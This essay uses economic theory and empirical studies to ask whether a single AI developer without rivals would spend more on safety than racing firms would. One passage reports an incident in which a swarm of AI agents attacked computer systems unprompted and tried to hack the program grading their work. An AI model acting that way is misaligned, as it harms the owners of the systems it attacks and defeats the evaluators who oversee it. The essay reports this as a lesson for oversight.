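Liability law can close part of the gap by making a firm pay for the harm it does to others. Suppose an accident would cost a developer $10 billion in lost business and do $200 billion of harm to outsiders. Without liability, cutting the chance of this accident by one percentage point is worth $100 million to the developer. If courts would make the developer pay for all the harm, the same cut is worth $2.1 billion to it, which equals the total expected loss the cut prevents for the developer and outsiders.

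But a firm can't pay more in damages than it has. If an accident did $5 trillion of harm to outsiders and left a $1 trillion developer otherwise intact, the victims could recover at most a fifth of their losses. In the $100 trillion disaster, liability would add nothing to the developer's incentive, because the disaster would already have destroyed everything the victims could claim. A monopolist does have more to lose in court than a smaller firm. It could pay in full for an accident that did $900 billion of harm, while one of three equal firms could pay for only about a third of it.

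Compulsory insurance can raise this limit if premiums depend on safety. Suppose a law made the $1 trillion developer buy cover for the other $4 trillion of damage from the $5 trillion accident. At a fair premium, cutting the risk by one percentage point would save the developer $40 billion a year in premiums, on top of reducing its own expected loss by $10 billion. This works only if insurers can tell how safe the system is and could pay $4 trillion, and both seem doubtful.

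The United States has applied such a scheme to nuclear power. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, studied the Price-Anderson Act, which then required nuclear plants to maintain about $660 million of cover. Private insurers supplied the first layer and considered a plant's safety when setting its premium. The second layer would come from charges on all reactor owners after an accident at any reactor. That gives owners a reason to watch one another, but an uncontested AI project might have no peers of comparable size to share the bill or check its work.

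A liability law's effect on safety also depends on whether it creates new liability or only moves it. In Tsoy's model, shifting part of the existing liability from the businesses to the AI provider doesn't change anyone's safety investment, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees. New liability makes preventing accidents more valuable, but it also makes AI less profitable, so the companies sell less of it and have less to gain from making each use safer.

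### Private and public owners

A government that doubts a private monopolist's incentives could run the project itself. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, analysed that choice for services such as prisons, where a contract can't spell out everything that matters. Their model treats ownership and competition separately, since a project may or may not have rivals under either kind of ownership.

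A prison manager can look for ways to cut costs, which usually lower quality a little, and for ways to improve quality. A private contractor can cut costs without approval and keeps the savings. But it has to bargain with the government to be paid for an improvement, and it gets half the value. A public manager needs approval for both kinds of change and gets a smaller share of the gains, because the government could carry out part of the manager's idea with someone else in charge.

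Suppose a cost cut would save 10, do 8 of damage to quality, and take effort that the manager counts as a loss of 3. Society would lose 1. A contractor makes the cut anyway, since it gains 10 for an effort of 3. A public manager does not, because the net gain to share with the government is only 2. Now suppose an improvement is worth 10 and takes an effort of 4. The contractor gets half the value, 5, and goes ahead. If the government could carry out 40% of the idea without the public manager, they bargain over the remaining 6, and the manager's half is 3, which is less than the effort. Private ownership is better overall in this example, because the cut and the improvement together produce a net gain of 5, while public ownership produces neither. If there were no improvement to make, public ownership would be better.

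Hart and colleagues proved that, in their model, private ownership always lowers costs but can raise or lower quality. The case for public ownership is strongest when cost-cutting does a lot of damage and improvements either matter little or come almost as readily from public employees. Research on catastrophe-only alignment only partly meets these conditions. Skipping a safety test could do enormous damage, which favours public ownership, but the field also needs better methods, which favours the owner with the stronger incentive to invent them.

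Two of the model's assumptions also make it uncertain how well it applies to AI. The first is that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings, which is plainly false for some safety tests. The government could pay to restore such a test if it knew that a contractor had dropped it, but it might not find out. The second, used in the main comparison, is that government officials want what is best for the public. A government in a hurry for military or political reasons could push its own managers to make the same cuts.

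Competition would solve the contractor's problem if customers could judge quality and choose among many suppliers, because the price would fall whenever quality did. Hart and colleagues thought this condition plausible for schools but probably false for health care. Good data from three industries show how much the effect of competition depends on it.

### Nuclear reactors under new owners

When American states deregulated electricity in the late 1990s and early 2000s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those the utilities kept, to remove the effect of nationwide trends.

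Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The improvement is more striking because the reactors also ran more. Hausman cites a study by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram that found the sold reactors' output rose by 10 percentage points after the sales.

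A later reanalysis, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), found much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns after correcting problems with the data and methods. The effect was no longer statistically significant if the analysis stopped before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. The studies therefore give little reason to think that private ownership in competitive markets made reactors less safe, but only weak evidence that it made them safer.

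Hausman suggests that the new owners cared about safety because a running reactor earns large profits and an incident can shut it down for months. The old utilities had less to lose because they could often recover their costs through regulated prices. Pressure from buyers played no part, since electricity from a careful plant is the same as electricity from a careless one. This explanation depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants. Such a regulator might influence a monopolist even more, because a profitable AI system would lose more money for every day it was offline.

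However, none of these is a direct measure of meltdown risk. Hausman had to assume that plants with fewer small incidents are less likely to have a catastrophic one. She warned that limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs.

### When customers want a lenient test

In many places, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, while other people breathe most of the pollution if it wrongly passes. Customers can judge very well how strict a garage is, and many therefore prefer a lenient one.

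In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 sites in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't compete by charging less. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. The pass rate averaged 93%, and each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised it by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, so about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The pass rate didn't rise with competition at sites that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those run by police departments, which had no customers to lose.

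The effect is small, but most of these garages already had competitors. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies Chile, where about half of the local markets have only one firm. The government decides when to admit a second firm, and it did so in 13 markets between 2013 and 2024. The paper follows individual vehicles through more than 15 million inspections to see what happened when a competitor arrived.

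The share of vehicles that passed at the existing firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For the emissions part of the inspection, it rose from 90% to about 95%, so the failure rate fell by about half. The increase was largest where there had been a monopoly, and further competitors added little, which would explain the small effect in New York. Pass rates began rising at least two quarters before the new firm opened, probably because the existing firm wanted a reputation for easy passes. Air pollution near these markets rose by about 20%.

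The government mostly added firms where the number of vehicles was growing, so entry was not random. But Barahona and colleagues compared the same vehicles at the same firms before and after entry, so a different mix of cars can't easily explain the change. They found no increase in traffic accidents, even though firms also passed more cars on safety. Drivers may have learned about bad brakes anyway, and they had their own reasons to fix them.

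The Chilean case is unusually direct evidence that a monopolist can be safer than competing firms. An honest monopolist lost no customers, because drivers had nowhere else to go, while a dishonest one risked losing its government licence. An AI project without rivals would be similarly free to refuse a customer's requests when they would endanger other people, whereas a developer with rivals might lose that customer to a more obliging system. But the Chilean monopolists only had to carry out a test that the state had designed and would check. Their honesty is little evidence that a monopolist would pay to invent a better test, or would behave as well without an inspector.

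### Hospitals with and without fixed prices

Patients want safe hospitals but can't easily tell which ones are safe. English hospitals have competed under two sets of rules, which led to opposite results.

In the 1990s, purchasers within the National Health Service negotiated prices with hospitals. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage reported in 2008 that, under this policy, hospitals with more competitors had shorter waiting times but higher death rates after heart attacks. Purchasers could see prices and waiting times, but the government didn't publish hospitals' death rates until 1999. The hospitals seem to have improved what purchasers could see at the expense of what they couldn't, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of jobs with several tasks would predict.

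From 2006, patients could choose their hospital and the government fixed the price of each treatment, so hospitals could attract patients only by offering better care or more convenience. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper compared areas where patients had more and fewer hospitals to choose from, before and after the reform. They reported in 2013 that, after the reform, competition reduced deaths, including those of heart-attack patients, and shortened hospital stays without raising costs. Heart-attack patients rarely choose where the ambulance takes them, so the fall in their death rate suggests that hospitals improved their care in general.

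Nicholas Bloom, Carol Propper and colleagues studied whether competition improved hospital management under the later rules. This is hard to tell, because good hospitals may drive others to close. They therefore relied on differences in the number of hospitals that came from politics. Governments avoid closing hospitals in constituencies where an election will be close, so those areas end up with more hospitals for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. In their 2015 study, an additional competitor raised management quality by about 0.4 standard deviations, and more heart-attack patients survived.

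Fixed prices alone don't explain the improvement, since New York fixed the price of emissions tests and competition still made garages more lenient. When prices are fixed, firms compete on whatever their customers want and can recognize. Patients want to survive, and by the late 2000s they and their doctors had somewhat better information about where they were most likely to. AI customers can recognize everyday errors, so competition could improve that part of safety. They can't yet tell whether a system would turn dangerous in circumstances nobody has tested, so for those flaws the hospitals of the 1990s are a closer comparison. A developer without rivals would no longer need to neglect hidden flaws to compete on visible performance, but its customers still couldn't reward it for finding them.

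## What do models of AI races imply for a single developer?

An AI developer that slows down to be careful may let a less careful rival finish first. Most models of AI races include two or more developers, but removing the rivals from the equations shows how much of the danger came from rivalry and how much would remain.

### Buying safety with a lead

Most of this work goes back to the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which sets how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability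 that its AI does not cause a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whichever team caused it. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, this assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally. If a rival wins safely, a team's payoff depends on a parameter called enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while at the maximum of 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

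Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower would choose one just below 0.3 and win, because it would then have a nearly 30% chance of a safe victory and would get nothing if the leader won. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.2, at which point the follower has no safety left to give up. The leader then wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4, because the follower's expected payoff would be 0.2 whether it overtook the leader or let it win. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so the leader is completely safe if its lead is at least as large as enmity.

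Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the average lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. The average chance of disaster is therefore 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Information also adds to the danger in *Racing to the precipice*, because teams that know more about one another take more risks.

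A single team would choose a safety level of 1 and run no risk. This is weaker support for an uncontested AI project than it looks, because it follows almost directly from the model's assumptions that safety's only drawback is lost speed and that speed is useful only for beating a rival. A single owner who wanted the profits this year rather than in ten years would have a reason to hurry that the model omits.

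### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modeled a race in which each firm divides a limited budget between speed, which raises its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI brings catastrophe. They found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves part of the pool from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

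A much simpler model than theirs shows one way this can happen. Suppose every firm has the same budget, which it divides between speed and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and the winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the fraction of its budget that it spent on safety. A firm gets nothing if it loses or if there is a disaster. Two firms would each spend a third of their budgets on speed, three firms 40%, and ten firms 47%, and the chance of disaster would equal that fraction. When a firm with half of all spending on speed spends 1% more, its chance of winning rises by only about 0.5% in relative terms, because the total also rises by 0.5%. For a firm with a tenth of the total, the gain is about 0.9%. A single firm would gain nothing by spending more, so it would spend next to nothing on speed.

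Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identified a critical market size. Each firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are fewer firms than this, but firms keep racing when there are more, even though the winner can then expect a loss. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever builds it if there is no disaster, every firm would lose 100 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The winner can expect 40 minus 60, a loss of 20. A firm that withdraws has an expected loss of 60, because another firm will build AGI and expose it to the same disaster. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

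If a single developer withdraws, nobody builds AGI and it loses nothing, so it would refuse a bet that the racing firms accept. It would do so even if it were neither patient nor public-spirited. However, it would still judge the bet by its own gains and losses. If the chance of disaster were 40%, it would expect to gain 20 and go ahead, whatever a disaster would do to everyone else.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the critical size. With fewer firms than that, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed, but with more firms they make it more dangerous. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. By the same logic, a government that rationed a single project's computing power could make it less safe, though that depends on the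 owner voluntarily spending the extra power on safety.

### Why two developers can be worse than ten

A year earlier, Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about larger numbers of players in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. The paper starts from the fear among physicists in 1942 that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. In the model, each player decides how powerful to make its technology, and beyond some level that nobody knows in advance, the technology destroys everyone. That risk depends only on the most reckless player's choice, but each player's own choice affects its chance of winning.

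A player that is more careful than the most reckless one lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it relaxes its restrictions until all the players are equally reckless. The player that most wants to win determines how reckless they all become.

Polborn gives a formula for the risk in a simple case, where the risk rises in proportion to the technology's power. The table applies this formula to a prize worth a tenth of what each player would lose in a disaster. A player with 10% more power than a rival has 1.3 times the rival's odds of winning in the middle column and 17 times in the last.

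| Players | Risk if power helps somewhat | Risk if power nearly decides the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

These are the safest outcomes the players could sustain. Complete recklessness by everyone is also stable, because then no player can reduce the risk by holding back alone.

Adding a second player creates the danger, and each further player reduces it. A small advantage over one equal rival raises a player's chance of winning by more than the same advantage over nine, so players gain less from recklessness when they have more rivals. The main loss from a disaster is the player's own death, which is just as bad for that player however many others die.

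This reasoning requires players to care more about survival than about winning. If the prize were ten times as large as the loss from a disaster, the most dangerous number of players would be four. In the simple budget race above, a firm loses only the prize it might have won if disaster strikes. That expected prize shrinks as rivals join, so each newcomer makes the others more willing to take risks. Whether a fifth AI developer adds to the danger may therefore depend on whether the people in charge fear a disaster for its own sake or mainly because they would lose their winnings.

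That disagreement matters less than it seems for an uncontested AI project, because in both models going from one developer to two makes things worse. But the zeros in Polborn's first row and the perfectly safe team in *Racing to the precipice* both depend on a weak assumption, that power is useful only for winning. Under that assumption, a player without rivals has no use for power. A real developer could sell a more powerful system for more money even if it had no rivals.

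### When a firm without a rival stops

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has the most informative model for the case of a single developer, because better technology earns more whether or not anyone is racing. Two firms advance at the same fixed speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While the leading technology is advancing, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. This risk comes from developing the technology, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

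Suppose a firm with no active rival could take one more step that would raise its profit by 3% for ever, with a 2% chance of destroying the business. The step is worth taking. If the next step offers only 1% more profit for the same 2% risk, the firm should stop. For very small steps this gives an exact rule:

stop when (growth of profit per unit of progress) ÷ (current profit) = hazard.

The firm's rule for when to stop doesn't depend on the interest rate or the size of its profit. The interest rate doesn't matter because the firm earns profit while it develops, rather than having to wait for it. The size of the profit doesn't matter because multiplying all profits by ten would raise the firm's potential losses and gains by the same proportion, so it would stop at the same point. A very profitable monopolist is therefore no more cautious than a modestly profitable one, unless further progress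 adds proportionally less to its profit.

A developer without rivals is often reluctant to innovate, for much the same reason as in Arrow's replacement effect. Arrow considered this reluctance a fault of monopoly, but it is a safeguard when each advance might destroy the world.

In one example, a firm's profit is (1 + own technology) ÷ (2 + own technology + rival's technology), which behaves like a share of a market of fixed size, and the hazard is a constant 0.1. Both firms start with zero technology and earn 0.5. If the rival never moves and the firm's technology is t, the proportional gain from advancing is 1 ÷ [(1 + t)(2 + t)]. This gain falls to 0.1, equal to the hazard, when t is 1.70. By then the firm earns 0.73 and has run a cumulative risk of 16%.

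Fudenberg and Koh prove that if both firms are racing, the leader never stops before the point at which a firm with a motionless rival would, here 1.70. They also prove that, if each firm is rational and sees at once when the other stops, the upper limit is the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival was about to freeze. When the two firms are level, the proportional gain is 1 ÷ [2(1 + t)], which falls to 0.1 when t is 4. If both firms get that far, they have run a 33% cumulative risk of disaster, and each still earns 0.5, the same as at the start.

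Fudenberg and Koh call the firm whose rival stays at zero a monopolist, but in this example it still shares its customers with the rival's old product. That resembles an AI developer whose customers could fall back on cheap, weaker systems. A true sole seller would already have the whole market and would gain nothing by advancing. The comparison changes with the way technology earns money:

| What better technology does | Hazard | Sole seller | Rival that never advances | Two racing firms, upper limit |
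|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins a larger share of a fixed market | 0.1 | stops at 0, no risk | 1.70, 16% | 4, 33% |
| Wins a larger share and enlarges the market | 0.1 | 9, 59% | 9.84, 63% | 14, 75% |
| Lowers costs, firms choose quantities | 0.5 | stops at 0, no risk | 0.51, 23% | 0.59, 25% |

The second row multiplies the profit in the first by 1 + own technology, so a firm's progress increases the total profit available. The third uses one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with Cournot competition. A sole seller is the safest in every row, but in the second it still accepts a 59% chance of disaster. The second row is probably the most relevant because AI developers expect to create large new markets, though its numbers are not based on real-world data.

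A single developer's larger advantage may be that it can stop without having to coordinate with a rival or trust one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if news that one firm has stopped reaches the other slowly, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. Information helps in this model, whereas it did harm in the older one, because a firm that stops can hope that its rival will see this and stop too. With their illustrative numbers for this case, however, perpetual racing is stable only if the news takes on average fifteen times as long to arrive as the disaster. Distrust does more harm than slow news. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop, neither ever stops, even if both are rational.

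The rule also assumes that the danger ends when development ends. If existing systems stay dangerous, stopping doesn't remove the risk, and the firm weighs the gain in profit only against any further increase in the hazard. It should stop when the proportional gain equals the growth of the hazard divided by the sum of the interest rate and the hazard. In the first two rows of the table, the hazard never grows. If it also persisted after a stop, even the firm with a motionless rival would never stop, because it would face the same danger either way and would earn more by continuing. A higher level of risk can also prolong development, because a firm that expects to be destroyed anyway has little future profit to lose.

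### Waiting for safety to catch up

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can pause and start again. The level of safety rises at a fixed rate, and there is danger only while the leading firm's capability is above it. Both firms race if the hazard is low and keep pace with safety if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities before releasing them, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts.

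In the cautious version of this game, a firm that is ahead may go some distance beyond the safe level and then pause until safety or the rival catches up. Leaders of the large AI companies publicly supported this kind of pacing in 2026, and the model shows that it can serve their own interests when the danger is great enough. It also shows why a single developer wouldn't necessarily hold back when the danger is modest.

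### The price of a month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a quantitative model of the AI race during "takeoff", the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous stage, but it also means living longer with systems that are already risky.

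Call V the amount by which the whole industry would reduce its total hazard by arriving one month later. With N labs, a single lab that delays by a month reduces the hazard by only V/N. In return it gives up two things. It receives its profits a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate, r. It also loses some of its chance of becoming the commercial leader, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds and π is the leader's prize as a share of everything the labs have at stake. Setting the benefit of delay equal to its cost and multiplying by N gives the value that a month must reach before a racing lab will accept the delay:

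V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5. With these values, a lab accepts a delay only if it is worth more than about 8.3% a month. Of that, 0.25 percentage points come from the discount rate, 0.5 from each lab ignoring how its speed affects the other two, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule that set one pace for all the labs to maximize their joint profit, they would accept any delay worth more than 0.25% a month.

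| Situation | Hurdle, % a month | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all labs | 0.25 | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.75 | 55 months | 12% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 15 months | 81% |

Gan's model assumes at least two labs, but setting N to 1 in the formula removes both the contest and the effect on other labs. Only r remains, so a single developer would choose the same pace as under the common rule, 69 months with a 6% risk. In the model, labs that published every capability finding immediately would also slow to that pace, because none of them could get ahead. But if just one of the three labs adopted that pace, the others would slow only partly, and the industry would get 27% of the benefit of a common rule.

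The 6% risk that the single developer accepts depends heavily on its patience. A discount rate of 0.25% a month, or 3% a year, is low for a technology company. On the same curve, an owner who discounted the future at 9% a year would accept a 12% risk, and one who discounted it at 33% a year would accept a 33% risk. Impatient investors could therefore reverse much of the reduction in risk that comes from having no rivals.

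The 6% also depends on the lead lasting for nearly six years. If the developer could delay by at most twelve months before rivals became a threat, its best option would be to take 30 months, which would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

Gan took the starting figure of 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating it from data, and chose κ so that racing labs would devote half of their computing power to capability research. The contest's large role is therefore whatever the other forces left unexplained. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the gain from ending the race shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of κ would lead the labs to choose the assumed pace. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely even in a race should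 expect a much smaller benefit from a single developer, and can't use Gan's calibration to measure it.

The slow pace is extreme. The developer would cut capability research from 50% of its computing power to 0.06% and devote nearly all of the rest to customers. The model leaves out what customers pay during development, so the owner doesn't have to weigh the revenue from a better product against the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, that revenue leads a firm without rivals to take risks.

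### How much society would want to spend

All these developers count only their own losses from a disaster. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, estimated how much a whole society should be willing to pay to reduce the risk. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person. If the danger would materialize within two decades, a society could justify spending 5% of national income every year to remove it, provided the spending worked.

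Jones checked this estimate with a model in which the returns to spending vary. In most of the cases Jones considered, spending at least 1% of national income a year was justified, even if future generations were given no value. An earlier draft compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a risk of death of roughly 0.3%.

At $100,000 each, about 340 million Americans would pay $34 trillion to avoid one percentage point of risk, while the $1 trillion monopolist in the earlier example would pay $10 billion. There may not be useful ways to spend $34 trillion, but removing competitors would do very little to close a gap of that size.

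### Slack, mistakes and safety work

The firms in these models always do what serves them best, so their managers are never slack. In Gan's model, slack would matter by slowing the growth of safety knowledge, which accumulates at a steady monthly rate. Half of the normal rate requires no dedicated computing power. If staff sheltered from competition learned a quarter less each month, and the developer knew this and adjusted its pace, the risk under the slow pace would rise only from 5.8% to 7.4%, a small increase compared with the danger of racing. A developer that didn't notice the slower learning would not wait longer to make up for it.

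Mistaken beliefs could do more damage. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that firms know the hazard exactly. Suppose the firm whose rival never moves believes that the hazard is 0.05 when it is really 0.1. It will stop at 3 instead of 1.70 and run a true risk of 26%, not far below the 33% limit for two racing firms that knew the truth. A race doesn't reliably correct such errors, because in Polborn's model the most eager player sets the level of risk for everyone, and an optimist about safety would behave much like an eager player. With a single developer, the risk depends on whether that developer has got the hazard right, and the developer that ended up so far ahead may well be the boldest competitor.

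Several of the models also leave out the decision to invest in alignment. In *Racing to Ruin* a firm can make itself safer only by stopping. Gan fixes safety research at 5% of computing power, because labs would otherwise move all the power they devote to customers into safety. When firms do choose their level of safety, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, safety competes with speed for resources, so a developer in no hurry has more left for safety. None of these models tests whether an owner would pay for difficult research that customers don't want.

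Fudenberg and Koh's second model depends most on this omission, because a developer in it can pause and rely on safety to improve without its help. That may be reasonable when many laboratories and universities are working on the problem. But an uncontested AI project might employ most of the people able to do the work and have the only systems worth studying. If it paused above the safe level and its safety team then slackened, safety would stop catching up and the pause would not reduce the danger.

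## Would an uncontested AI project invest in alignment or grow complacent?

A developer without rivals has more time, but that time makes its systems safer only if someone uses it for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, provided that developers use it for alignment research. Whether an uncontested project would do so depends on what work its owner and staff have reason to do.

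### Predictions for three kinds of work

Capability work is the easiest case, because economists' models of innovation describe it directly. The replacement effect hardly weakens the incentive for a breakthrough, so an owner who expects the next system to do the work of whole professions would still want it built. Managers might work more slowly without a rival close behind, but the owner could see the results and pay managers for them. Progress would probably be slower than in a race but would not stop.

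Commercial alignment would probably continue too, because better reliability could still attract customers that had held off, even though unhappy customers couldn't switch to an equally good system.

The case for expecting a monopolist to invest is weakest for alignment work that only helps prevent a catastrophe. A monopolist has more reason to prevent a disaster than one of several competitors does, but it still ignores most of the loss. This work is also hard for owners to observe and easy for managers to postpone. American managers who had less to fear from takeovers seem to have neglected decisions of that kind.

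The table shows what each theory predicts for a project that has lost its rivals. Nobody has observed such a project, so every prediction involves some inference. A dagger (†) marks predictions that need a further inference because the original research did not deal with that kind of work.

| Theory | Capability | Commercial alignment | Catastrophe-only alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement effect | Fewer small improvements, little change to breakthroughs | Less work that only pleases existing users† | No prediction, because the work brings in no profit |
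| Pre-emption | Less if a rival was sure to succeed, perhaps more for an uncertain breakthrough | Less, because customers can't leave† | Less reason to skip it, but no new reason to do it† |
| Inverted-U | No prediction, because every industry in the model has two firms | No prediction | No prediction |
| Managerial slack | Some delay, limited by bonuses for visible results† | Some neglect, limited by complaints† | The largest shortfall, unless staff value the work† |
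| Shelter for slow research | More exploration, if somebody later checks the results | Less effort on quick, visible improvements† | More careful work, if the owner or staff want it† |
| Monopoly spending on safety | Not covered | Too little or too much, depending on the last customers to buy | More than one of several firms would spend, far less than society would want |
| AI race models | Slower, and possibly an earlier stop | Not covered | Less danger from haste, but little evidence on whether the owner would pay for research |

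### Time gained and time used

Suppose a safety test costs $200 million and takes three months, and a rival would take $2 billion of the developer's business during the delay. The developer runs the test only if it is worth more than $2.2 billion to the owner. Without the rival, the test is worth no more to the owner, but the threshold falls to $200 million, ignoring the cost of receiving revenue three months late. The developer would now run a test worth $1 billion to the owner, but still not one worth $50 million, however much that test is worth to everyone else.

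Slack can slow capability work as well as alignment work. Suppose that at full effort a project needs 24 months to build a dangerous system and 30 months to learn how to control it, so the system arrives six months before the project can control it. If everyone does a quarter less each month, these times become 32 and 40 months, and the gap grows to eight months. If only the alignment work slows by a quarter, the gap grows to 16 months.

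Slack within the project helps only if people outside it keep working on alignment. If outsiders did a third of the alignment research at their usual pace, that research would take 36 months instead of 40, and the gap would shrink to four months. An uncontested project that had hired most alignment researchers, or that kept its systems secret, would lose that benefit.

A leader that could still be overtaken has a reason to keep working hard, but mostly on whatever protects its lead. A secure leader has neither that pressure to work hard nor a reason to hurry. The people inside the project may also misjudge which position they are in. They will go on cutting corners if they wrongly believe a rival is close, and may waste the early months and then rush if they wrongly believe they are safe.

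A single Western AI project might well still face competition from China. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the West merged its leading AI projects or closed all but one. It notes that a larger American lead over China would give the United States less reason to race. But China might respond to a merger by speeding up its own work or trying harder to steal the project's models. If China stayed close behind, the merged Western project would be a threatened monopolist and could still feel pressure to rush.

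### Judging a project that has no peers

Suppose a project's safety team reports 12 serious flaws in a new model. If other developers usually find about 40 in comparable models, an overseer knows to ask why this team found so few. If no comparable model exists, the overseer can't tell whether the model has unusually few flaws or the team missed many of them.

Competitors also have a motive to look for each other's mistakes. Forethought warns that with a single project, fewer people would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) recommends that developers test one another's models, partly because each has its own blind spots. OpenAI and Anthropic piloted this in 2025.

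The value of a second test depends on how independent it is of the first. If two teams each miss 30% of dangerous flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 9%. But two teams inside one project may share tools, assumptions and a boss. If the second team overlooks four-fifths of what the first one missed, 24% of the flaws remain. An owner who used a second internal team in place of outside rivals could therefore get much less protection than two independent teams would provide.

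Developers also learn from each other's accidents. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei urged every leading developer to act as if its own agents had done this. A project without peers could learn only from its own accidents, and outsiders might never hear of them.

As a partial remedy, Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, with access like that of employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes station in banks. At a project without rivals, such evaluators could probably detect a broken promise or an abandoned test. They would find it harder to judge whether a different team would have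 done better, because they would have no other leading developer to compare it with. It would also be difficult for them to stay independent if the only organisation they studied paid them or could end their access.

### Who would own the project?

How much an owner would spend on safety depends on whose losses it counts. In the earlier example, where an AI disaster would cost the industry $1 trillion and the world $100 trillion, a monopolist interested only in money would spend $22 billion and leave a 3.2% chance of disaster. By the same formula, a state that owned the project and counted all its citizens' losses would spend $148 billion and leave a 0.6% chance, if those citizens would bear a quarter of the damage. A consortium of countries whose citizens would bear 60% of the damage would spend $235 billion and leave a 0.4% chance. These figures assume that officials care about the whole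 loss and that their staff do the work, and either assumption could be wrong.

A company may also want more than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its legal purpose includes a public good as well as returns to shareholders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. New shareholders might be less willing to give up revenue, especially if the company could no longer argue that careful work won customers from rivals.

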